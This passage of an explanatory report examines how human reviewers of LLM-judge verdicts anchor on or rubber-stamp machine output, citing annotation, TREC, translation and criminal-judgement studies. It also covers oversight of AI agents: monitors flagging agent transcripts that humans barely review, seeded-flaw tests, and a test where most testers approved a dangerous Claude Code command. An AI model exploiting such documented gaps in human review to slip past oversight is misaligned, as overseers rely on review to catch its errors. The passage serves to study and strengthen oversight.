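Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect against a blind control group. They collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 paid online crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations held in New York in 2022 about community resources and vaccination during the pandemic. The workers marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

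The control group saw only the excerpt. Three other groups also saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed. One group saw them as a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw a list that named AI as the source, and the third saw the labels already highlighted in the answer form. Each worker was in only one group.

The suggestions didn't save time, although the researchers had expected them to. The control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, the groups with lists 78 and 79, and the group with highlighted labels 66. In a repetition with conversations from Boston, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time, so the result is not good evidence that suggestions slow people down.

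The suggestions changed the labels a great deal. In the control group, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. In the groups that saw the suggestions, including the one that knew they came from AI, the majority chose 81% to 87%. In the model, *w* was between 0.68 and 0.78. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

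Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4 by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 over the 20 themes against the control group's labels, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated this with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62, yet each model scored 0.79 against labels that its own suggestions had helped to shape.

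Such labels can't test the judge. A test should show whether the judge would match a person who reached a verdict independently, but here at least two thirds of the possible disagreements over GPT-4's proposals disappeared once people had seen them. The higher F1 therefore partly measures how readily people accepted the suggestions. Adding reviewers would not solve the problem, because they would all see the same suggestions and could make the same mistakes.

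Workers in the New York task may have accepted GPT-4's suggestions because they were good. Those who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group. The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show whether their labels were better or worse. Either way, the labels can't be used to test GPT-4, because its score would have risen even if people had accepted poor suggestions.

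The difference can also affect conclusions about the communities being studied. The control group applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motivation for vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common. An analyst using the assisted labels would conclude that data mattered much more to these communities than an analyst using the control group's labels would.

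The task was deliberately ambiguous and the workers were not specialists, so trained experts may be more likely to keep their own judgement. The GPT-4 version was also from 2023. A better judge would be right in more of the disagreements, which would improve the assisted labels, but the labels would still not be independent of the judge.

### Assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels

Trained assessors appear to be less easily swayed. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examines the task of deciding whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, which also arises in grading research agents. Assessors for TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, judged answers from 45 systems and labelled the support for each sentence as full, partial or none. They made 6,742 judgements from scratch on 22 topics,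 and 4,165 on another 14 topics after seeing GPT-4o's label.

Assessors gave exactly the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they could see its label. The published figures imply that kappa rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. If blind agreement would have been the same on both sets of topics, *w* was about 0.37.

The extra agreement came entirely from a drop in small disagreements. When assessors worked from scratch, 37% of their labels were one step away from GPT-4o's, for example partial instead of full support, and 7% were two steps away. When they could see GPT-4o's label, the shares were 20% and 8%. Assessors seem to have deferred to the label in borderline cases but not when it looked obviously wrong. If so, *w* is not a constant, and reviewers are more likely to accept a judge's plausible mistakes than its obvious ones.

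The main weakness of the comparison is that no topic was judged both ways. The rise in agreement is consistent with anchoring, but some or all of it could have come from the 14 topics being easier. If blind agreement on them would have been 65%, *w* was only 0.20. If it would have been 72%, there was no anchoring.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), from the same TREC evaluation, comes closer to isolating the cause. Assessors judged how relevant passages were to a query. Some worked from scratch. Others received a shortlist from which GPT-4o had removed passages it considered irrelevant, either with its grades hidden or with them visible. The researchers then ranked the search systems on each topic twice, once using the assessors' grades and once using GPT-4o's. The average rank correlation between the two was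 0.55 when assessors worked from scratch, 0.62 with the shortlist alone and 0.72 with visible grades. Most of the increase appeared when the grades became visible, although the conditions again covered different topics, which the assessors had chosen.

The overall ranking of the systems, averaged over all topics, did not move closer to GPT-4o's in the same way. Its correlation with GPT-4o's ranking was 0.89 when people graded from scratch and 0.87 when they saw GPT-4o's grades first. In the support study, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.79 on one of the two measures, though the smaller number of topics may explain this. Anchoring may therefore do little harm to a team that only wants to know which agent is best, but it does more harm to a team that uses single verdicts to find out where its judge fails.

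To find out who was right when assessors and GPT-4o disagreed, Thakur and colleagues also had another person grade 537 of these cases from scratch. On topics where the original assessors had also worked from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o in 51% of cases (kappa 0.29) and the original assessor in 31% (kappa −0.03). On the other topics, the figures were 52% (0.27) and 37% (0.07). Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. The researchers conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task.

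The re-check supports a narrower conclusion because it sampled only disagreements, so it could not reveal errors that an assessor and GPT-4o shared. If an assessor wrongly accepted GPT-4o's label, the case counted as agreement and was left out of the re-check. The result also depends on one person's judgement.

It does allow a rough estimate of how much visible labels might have improved accuracy. If the further person was always right, and assessors adopted GPT-4o's label in 37% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, their accuracy would have risen by 0.37 × 0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31), or about 3 percentage points. Agreement rose by 16 points. So even when a visible label improves the grades, the rise in agreement can be much larger than the improvement. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to earlier studies that took high agreement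 between annotators as proof that pre-filled labels worked.

### Wrong advice without blind agreement

None of these studies controlled when the machine was wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) did, in two experiments on judging the guilt of fictional defendants. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing to either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

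All participants judged each case twice, rating the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. For one answer, they saw the AI's verdict and confirmed or changed it. For the other, they gave their own judgement without seeing a verdict. One group saw the AI's verdict before giving their own judgement, and the other group saw it afterwards. These were the results for the case in which the AI was wrong:

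| | AI verdict first (76 people) | Own judgement first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer with AI verdict visible was right | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Answer with AI verdict visible was "medium" (implied) | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Answer with AI verdict visible agreed with the AI | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who had already seen the wrong verdict were much less accurate when they judged for themselves. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong verdict, though, and the difference between the groups was too small to analyse. The most common response was to choose "medium", and the people who did so did not trust the AI enough to follow it but no longer trusted the witnesses enough to contradict it.

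Judging first did not significantly improve final decisions. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right on their own, but only 32 (43.2%) were still right after seeing the wrong verdict. In the other group, 34.2% made the right final decision. A sample of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit, so the second experiment matters.

It had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI verdict. The witness statements were clearer, and people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first gave an average of 18, and those who had seen the AI's verdict gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong verdict moved judgements by about ten points, but on average they stayed on the correct side of the scale. Again, few people agreed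 with the AI when it was wrong. Of those who saw its verdict first, 24.2% accepted at least one of the three wrong verdicts, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first. With the verdicts visible, 29.5% and 31.3% of these groups, respectively, got all three cases right.

Correct advice had a less certain effect. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's verdict judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. There was no significant difference in the second experiment.

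Five out of six participants in the study's first experiment rejected the wrong verdict. Dietz therefore overstates the result when citing the study, along with one other paper, for the claim that verify-and-correct review leads to "blind agreement even when the judge is wrong". The study does support the concern that a wrong verdict can damage a person's judgement even when the person notices something is wrong. A team that counts only how often reviewers overrule the judge would miss this, because a reviewer who changes a wrong "pass" to "borderline" appears to be exercising oversight.

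### Judging first as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record a grade before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think harder about a suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their choice, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

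When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the three more demanding designs taken together, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI were right 49% of the time in these cases, so the demanding designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, people were right about as often with the demanding designs (57%) as with immediate display (56%). Both were better than no AI (42%) because the suggestions were usually right.

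Buçinca and colleagues reported this experiment's main results for the three demanding designs together and found no significant differences between them. The benefit may therefore have come from any kind of interruption, although Agudo and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence for judging first. Agudo and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen that tested the order more directly. People predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial were most accurate when they gave their own estimate first and then revised it.

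More recent evidence from medicine suggests that experts move substantially toward a machine's advice even after making their own estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' initial estimates with those they gave after seeing AI advice. The average weight of advice, which measures how far an expert moves from the initial estimate toward the advice, was 0.51, where 1 means adopting the advice fully. The effect was stronger under time pressure, and it occurred both when the advice would improve the expert's estimate and when it would make it worse. The average could mean that experts usually moved about halfway, or that they adopted the advice in about half of the cases and ignored it in the rest.

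The evidence that judging first improves the final decision is therefore mixed, but there is much stronger evidence that it preserves an independent judgement, as long as the team keeps the first grade. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the judgements that people made before seeing the machine's wrong verdict were right almost twice as often as those made afterwards. A team testing an LLM judge should keep the reviewer's first grade on record and use it as the reference, though the reviewer can still see the machine's verdict later and comment on it. If the grade and the verdict differ, a third person can decide, which is close to what Agudo and colleagues recommend.

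Grading before seeing the judge's verdict may take less extra time than it seems. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiologists who saw AI results at the start with others who first made a provisional decision. The provisional decision did not lengthen the task, but the radiologists who made one rated the AI's advice as less useful. Reading takes up most of the time spent reviewing a long agent report, so writing down a grade first should add little. Reviewers who don't read the report properly would save time by seeing the verdict first, but their grades would also be less useful.

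### Where pre-filled marks helped

The best case for showing people the machine's work comes from evaluating machine translation. Reviewers in that field usually mark each error in a translation and its severity. In a simplified version of this method, they then score the translation from 0 to 100. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) used GPT-4 to mark possible errors in advance. Professional translators corrected the marks and then scored the translation without a suggested score from the machine.

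When people saw the machine's marks first, the time they spent per text segment, which determines the cost, fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but mainly because the machine had supplied so many marks.

Translators scored more consistently when they saw the machine's marks first. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and the correlation between a translator's scores for the same texts two months apart rose from 0.22 to 0.49. Anchoring on the same marks can also make scores more consistent, so consistency alone is little evidence of accuracy. But the assisted scores also matched a separate set of ratings, by experts who had not seen the machine's marks, better than the unassisted scores did.

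The researchers also planted nonsense in some translations and left it unmarked, to see whether translators would look beyond the machine's marks. Assisted translators marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for unassisted translators. But they scored the damaged text lower than the intact one less often, in 76% of cases compared with 86%.

Those tests show whether people overlook errors the machine has missed, while *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept errors that don't exist. The researchers added false error marks to existing human annotations and asked professional translators to review the annotations, without saying where any of the marks came from. The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. The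 median translator kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German.

When Riley and colleagues gave translators genuine machine annotations, the translators kept only about half of the marks unchanged. They also marked additional errors, roughly twice as many as the machine had marked, so they did more than approve its list. Their annotations agreed better with those of other people who had worked without the machine. This is stronger evidence of quality than agreement with the machine would be, because its suggestions had not influenced those people.

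However, the translators who reviewed the machine's marks had already annotated the same texts from scratch, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look rather than from the machine. Riley and colleagues found that people also improved their annotations when they reviewed their own earlier ones, mainly by finding errors they had missed. The study's claim that the machine's marks improve quality without extra human work would be better supported if the reviewers had been new to the texts.

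Even so, pre-filled marks probably do less harm here than a pre-filled verdict would. Each mark points to a few words that a translator can check against the original, so it serves partly as evidence. Accepting a false mark also affects only part of the score, while accepting a wrong "pass" for an agent's report makes the whole grade wrong.

Some errors are harder to spot than others. Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people company tables with a pre-filled emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Reviewers recognised 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required applying a rule about which emissions count. Marks in a research agent's report could vary as much in usefulness, because a reviewer can quickly check a date but not whether the agent has drawn the right conclusion from ten sources.

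Zouhar and colleagues advise against using their method to evaluate automatic metrics, because the reviewers' marks are biased towards the metric that supplied the suggestions. They noticed that both the machine's marks and the assisted human scores ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. GPT-4 had also produced the marks, so the result may reflect a bias towards its own output. Pre-filled marks may therefore improve human grades of translations but make those grades unsuitable for judging the machine that produced the marks.

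### Feeding anchored corrections back to the judge

Some teams add reviewers' corrections to the judge's prompt as examples, so that it will grade later reports more as a person would. If the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts first, some of those examples will contain mistakes that the judge made and the reviewers approved.

Suppose an LLM judge grades 100 reports on the semiconductor shortage and gets 10 wrong. Four of the 10 have glaring faults, such as a missing section, and reviewers correct those verdicts. The other six cite real sources that don't quite support the claims. The judge passed them, and the reviewers, who saw the passes first, let them stand. The team then adds all 100 reviewed verdicts to the judge's prompt. At best, the judge now handles missing sections correctly but still passes the doubtful citations. On the next 100 reports of the same kind, it makes six errors and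 the reviewers accept them all. Measured agreement between judge and reviewers is now 100%, so the team has no reason to look for the remaining errors, which its review process can't detect.

The examples could also make the judge worse. A judge whose verdicts on loosely supported claims were previously uncertain would now have six approved examples of passing them, and might generalise to other cases. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) assumes that the same answer may receive a different score depending on which other examples the judge has seen, and its method inserts a scored example into the prompt to anchor the judge's scale. Even one wrongly scored example would presumably anchor the scale too, and could affect the scores of otherwise unrelated reports.

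Dietz argues that errors compound when teams use such contaminated judgements to train or calibrate a judge. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that mistakes reviewers accept enter the data for the next generation of models. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures the effect over repeated rounds. Errors that reviewers fail to correct will almost inevitably persist, but whether they grow depends on how the judge generalises from the examples, which could vary between models.

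An experiment could settle this by starting with two copies of the same judge. One would receive corrections from reviewers who had seen its verdicts, and the other would receive grades from people who had worked blind. After several rounds, the researchers would compare both copies' verdicts with blind grades that neither had seen. A team can run a similar check in practice by keeping some blind grades out of the judge's prompt. If the judge's agreement with the reviewers keeps rising but its agreement with the held-out grades does not, the corrections are no longer making it more accurate.

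## When review becomes routine approval

Anchored and rubber-stamping reviewers both agree with the machine too often, but an anchored reviewer still reads the report, while a rubber-stamping one has more or less stopped. Anchoring is most harmful in borderline cases, whereas a rubber-stamping reviewer passes a report with a missing section as readily as one with a doubtful citation. Dietz and colleagues use the term "rubber-stamp effect" both for people who conform to a verdict they have just seen and for people whose checking turns into passive agreement as they tire of a repetitive task.

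Deferring to the machine's verdict and not reading the report need different remedies. Asking reviewers to grade before they see the verdict preserves an independent judgement only if they read the report, because those who don't will write down "pass" anyway.

### Why reviewers stop looking

A reviewer who has confirmed 200 correct verdicts in a row has learned that checking rarely changes anything. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when it is wrong. Researchers have found it in aviation, healthcare, military work and industrial process control. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient.

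Checking less can even be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a reviewer checks a draft against a company's financial statement. Looking up one line takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that, a sensible reviewer will skip some checks. If other people suffer most of the harm from errors, and the reviewer bears only a tenth of the lost time, the reviewer has no reason to check every line until the chance of an error reaches 45%.

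Rare errors are also harder to notice, even for people who are trying. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they began to miss more of them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a research report is a different task from scanning an image, but someone reviewing a good LLM judge is also looking for rare errors.

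Time pressure makes routine approval more likely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work per week, of which people review about 50. At that pace, reviewers would need almost two years to get through an incident that produced 5,000 flags needing human review. They could work faster in an emergency, but the report argues that such volumes force a choice between rubber-stamping and handing the review to more AI agents.

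Disagreeing with the machine usually takes more work than agreeing. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. They made fewer corrections than the other half and accepted more wrong figures, but they also overturned fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. Many review tools likewise let reviewers approve a verdict with a single click but require a written explanation to reject it.

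Reviewers sometimes approve an error because they have no way to see it, and asking them to concentrate harder would achieve little. In *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) point out that a person at the end of the process may reject an implausible recommendation but can't detect that an earlier search left something out unless the interface shows it. They regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

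### How often people approve in practice

The RisCanvi system estimates whether prison inmates in Catalonia, Spain, will reoffend. It shows officials its assessment, with one button to validate it and another to modify it. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet 18% of the people it rated high risk went on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). The system doesn't display that figure, so the officials probably didn't know it.

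The 3.2% disagreement rate covers all ratings, while the 18% reoffending rate covers only inmates rated high risk. If RisCanvi rated one inmate in five as high risk and every disagreement concerned one of them, officials would overturn 16% of the high-risk ratings, although 82% of the inmates with that rating would not reoffend. That gap is still large, but officials can't know in advance who will reoffend, and a high-risk rating may be a reasonable precaution if other inmates reoffend much less often. One would expect these figures from cautious officials with no better information as well as from officials who don't check the ratings, so they don't prove rubber-stamping, although they are often taken as proof of it.

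Users of AI agents approve requests at similar rates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts and called the problem "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a rate of 97%.

Both figures leave out users who were no longer asked for approval. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The Decoder reported that even new users ran about 20% of sessions with fully automatic approval.

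However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the work in words, and users often have their own ideas about how to do it, so many of these rejections may reflect a preference rather than an error the user found. Still, they show that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. Answering a permission prompt differs from grading, but someone reviewing an LLM judge's verdicts is in much the same position, because most of the machine's decisions are fine and approving one takes a click.

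### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Suppose an LLM judge gets 5% of its pass-or-fail verdicts wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of those errors and never overturn a correct verdict. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 50 are wrong. The reviewers correct 20 and approve the other 30, so passed errors make up 3% of all items. The log shows an approval rate of 98%. More generally,

passed errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

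approval rate = 1 − error rate × catch rate − (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

where the false alarm rate is the share of correct verdicts that reviewers overturn. Very different situations lead to the same approval rate:

| | Judge's error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Wrong verdicts after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent judge, careful reviewer | 2% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
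| Fair judge, mediocre reviewer | 5% | 40% | 0% | 98% | 3% |
| Poor judge, inattentive reviewer | 20% | 10% | 0% | 98% | 18% |
| Fair judge, reviewer who rejects at random | 5% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 6.8% |

In the last row, the review leaves the grades worse than the judge's own, because the reviewer spoils more correct verdicts than they repair.

A very short review time is good evidence of rubber-stamping, since nobody can read a long report in five seconds, but a longer time shows little about how well the reviewer checked. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and took equally long whether their own answer was right or wrong.

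### A test with 1,053 people

To tell the rows of this table apart, someone has to know which of the machine's decisions are wrong. Anthropic arranged a test of permission prompts in which this was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

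Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic built to replace most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts imply that a tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed.

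The testers also caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their attention may have declined, which would fit the research on vigilance. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default, and an independent repetition would be more convincing. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The comparison also omits how often each side would have blocked a harmless command. Even so, it is hard to attribute a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands to anchoring. Most of the testers had probably stopped reading the prompts.

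### Why people resist more in the laboratory

Many laboratory studies report more favourable results for human review. In one of Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging guilt, five out of six people rejected the AI's wrong verdict, while RisCanvi's users reject almost none of its outputs.

Part of this contrast comes from comparing different rates. Experiments usually report how many *wrong* verdicts people accept, while logs from real use show how many of *all* verdicts they accept. If a machine is right 95% of the time, and reviewers accept all its correct verdicts and reject five sixths of its wrong ones, they approve 95.8% of its verdicts. A real system could therefore have an approval rate of 96% even if its users were as careful as the participants in the experiments.

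But Anthropic's testers accepted 86% of the commands they should have rejected, so some of the difference is real. Errors are common in the laboratory. One in three AI verdicts was wrong in the experiment on guilt, and four of the last seven figures were wrong in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Participants also judge only a handful of cases, and judging them is the whole task, while a permission prompt interrupts other work.

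Studies also differ in what participants are told about the machine. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants made their own predictions about reoffending before seeing a computer's. They knew the program was right only 68% of the time, and they changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. RisCanvi's users see its assessment first and are not told how accurate it is. Laboratory results like this are better evidence of what people can do under good conditions than of what they do when they have a long queue of cases to review.

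### Measuring attention with seeded errors

A team can run a similar test on its own reviewers. Dietz and colleagues propose inserting randomly flipped or deliberately misleading labels into the work and counting how many the reviewers flag. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents from the United States. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't.

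To plant such seeded errors, the team starts with reports whose correct grades it already knows, preferably because several people agreed on them in blind grading. It reverses the judge's verdict on some of them, rewrites any explanation to match, and mixes them into the ordinary queue at random. Some seeds should be bad reports marked "pass" and others good reports marked "fail", since reviewers may be better at spotting one kind. The team also needs known reports with correct verdicts, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every seed. Afterwards it removes the seeds, so that they don't distort the agent's score or end up as examples in the judge's prompt. Then

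catch rate = seeded errors corrected / seeded errors planted

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers correct 20 real errors and their catch rate is 40%, there were probably about 20/0.40 = 50 real errors, of which 30 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones.

With few seeds, the estimated catch rate is very uncertain. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 64%. Across that range, the number of genuine errors left in the example could be between 11 and 85. With 80 of 200 seeds caught, the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%. But if only one item in 50 is a seed, the team has to put 10,000 items through review to use 200 seeds. Estimates for individual reviewers are even less certain. Someone who catches none of 4 seeds could have a true catch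 rate as high as 60%.

A low catch rate doesn't always mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because the errors may just be hard to find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers. In one, 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine. Both groups were asked to criticise a paper rather than approve a machine's verdict on it. To tell whether difficulty or routine approval explains a low catch rate, a team should give the same seeded reports to people who grade blind. If blind graders catch 45% of the faults and reviewers catch 40%, the main problem is difficulty. If blind graders catch 90% and reviewers still catch 40%, the reviewers are probably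 approving reports without checking them.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work, including work that no person would normally see. A flaw counts as missed only if neither the automated monitors nor a person catches it. If the monitors miss 10% of flaws and people catch 40% of those, 6% get past both. In practice, people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity, so they would rarely see a flaw that the monitors had not flagged, and the share missed would be closer to 10%. The report notes that companies have tested their monitors with planted failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

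### Do seeds measure ordinary review?

Seeded errors are artificial, so the catch rate measured with them may be inaccurate. A verdict flipped at random is often obviously wrong, such as a "pass" for a report that never answers the question, while a judge's real errors tend to involve harder cases. The measured catch rate would then be too high. Deliberately subtle seeds could make it too low. A team can instead find some of the judge's real errors by blind grading and show them, with the judge's original verdict and explanation, to reviewers who haven't seen them.

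Seeds also make errors more common. If the judge is wrong on 2% of items and the team seeds another 5%, reviewers meet about three and a half times as many errors as before. The research on rare targets suggests that they will then look more carefully. *Counting the Bandages* similarly found that reviewers checked more when they were told the error rate was higher, but those reviewers were sessions of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the result is only suggestive for people. Pistillo and colleagues accept that tests with seeded errors plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real ones, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

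How much this matters depends on how long the seeds stay. If a team plants them for only one week, the catch rate describes reviewing in that week, which may be unusually careful. If seeds are always present and reviewers know it, the extra attention becomes part of the normal process, so the catch rate describes that process fairly and the seeding also improves review. A few errors may not be enough to change people's habits, though. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures wrong for some participants and correct for others, and found no difference in how well the two groups handled the next seven.

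*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a measure that uses real errors found under ordinary conditions instead of artificial ones. Companies would record what kind of human review each AI-generated output received, then track how many defects were found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. But the results arrive late, and a defect that nobody discovers counts as a success. The second problem is serious for research reports, whose readers may never check a citation, but less so for software, where people are more likely to notice bugs.

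### Trials of remedies

#### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to remind reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants judged whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, always on images with the same 60-to-40 split. The participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

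The table shows how often people misclassified the images on which the AI was wrong, while its suggestions were visible.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% (told "20% wrong"), 20% (told "80% correct") | 29% | – |
| 2 (198 people online) | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 (243 people online) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, stating the error rate helped, but stating the equivalent accuracy had no clear effect. A general warning that AI can be biased and wrong helped in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third. People in the third experiment who worked without the AI made almost no mistakes on these images, while those who had it followed its wrong suggestions about a third of the time, whether or not they had been warned.

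Lack of awareness can't fully explain this, because participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but didn't use that knowledge. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who saw the AI's suggestions said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

Vicente and Matute report that the warning had a more lasting benefit after the AI was switched off, but their third experiment is weak evidence that the warning itself helped. Unwarned participants kept making the AI's mistake on 24% of the relevant images, significantly more than the 6% rate among people who had never had its help. Warned participants made it on 15%, which was not significantly different from 6%. The evidence is weak because 15% was not significantly different from 24% either.

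#### Incentives and choice of reviewers

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it had no consistent effect. The sum was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so a better reward might do more. Dietz and colleagues suggest rewarding people specifically for finding errors in the machine's labels. This would encourage them to look for errors, but could also encourage false alarms unless they were penalised for wrongly overturning verdicts.

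Who did the reviewing mattered more than the bonus. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than those who liked it. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so scepticism may not have been the cause, and making people more sceptical might not have the same effect.

Training appears to help only a little. In the peer review experiments, short training packages modestly increased the number of planted errors that reviewers found. A meta-analysis cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found that interventions aimed at reviewers raised review quality by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect.

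#### Required evidence and smaller queues

Beck and colleagues asked people for a corrected value only when they rejected a figure, and this requirement discouraged rejections. A fairer design would require evidence for either decision. A reviewer who approves a citation, for example, would have to mark the sentence in the source that supports it. Approving would then no longer be the easier choice, and it would be difficult to approve a report without opening its sources. The experiment didn't test this design, so its benefit remains a reasonable guess.

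Smaller queues should help if attention declines over a session, as it seemed to in Anthropic's test. But that study did not randomly assign people to short and long sessions. Testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions alone would leave most of the problem unsolved. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests instead giving people fewer decisions, limited to matters where they have an opinion and enough information to defend it.

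## Where LLM judges err, and whether people err in the same places

The best way to divide the work between people and LLM judges depends on how often current judges err, on which outputs, and whether people err on the same ones. Careless human review of a judge's verdicts does little harm if the judge is nearly always right. If the judge is often wrong, review helps only when people notice the judge's errors.

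### Agreement with people on agent runs

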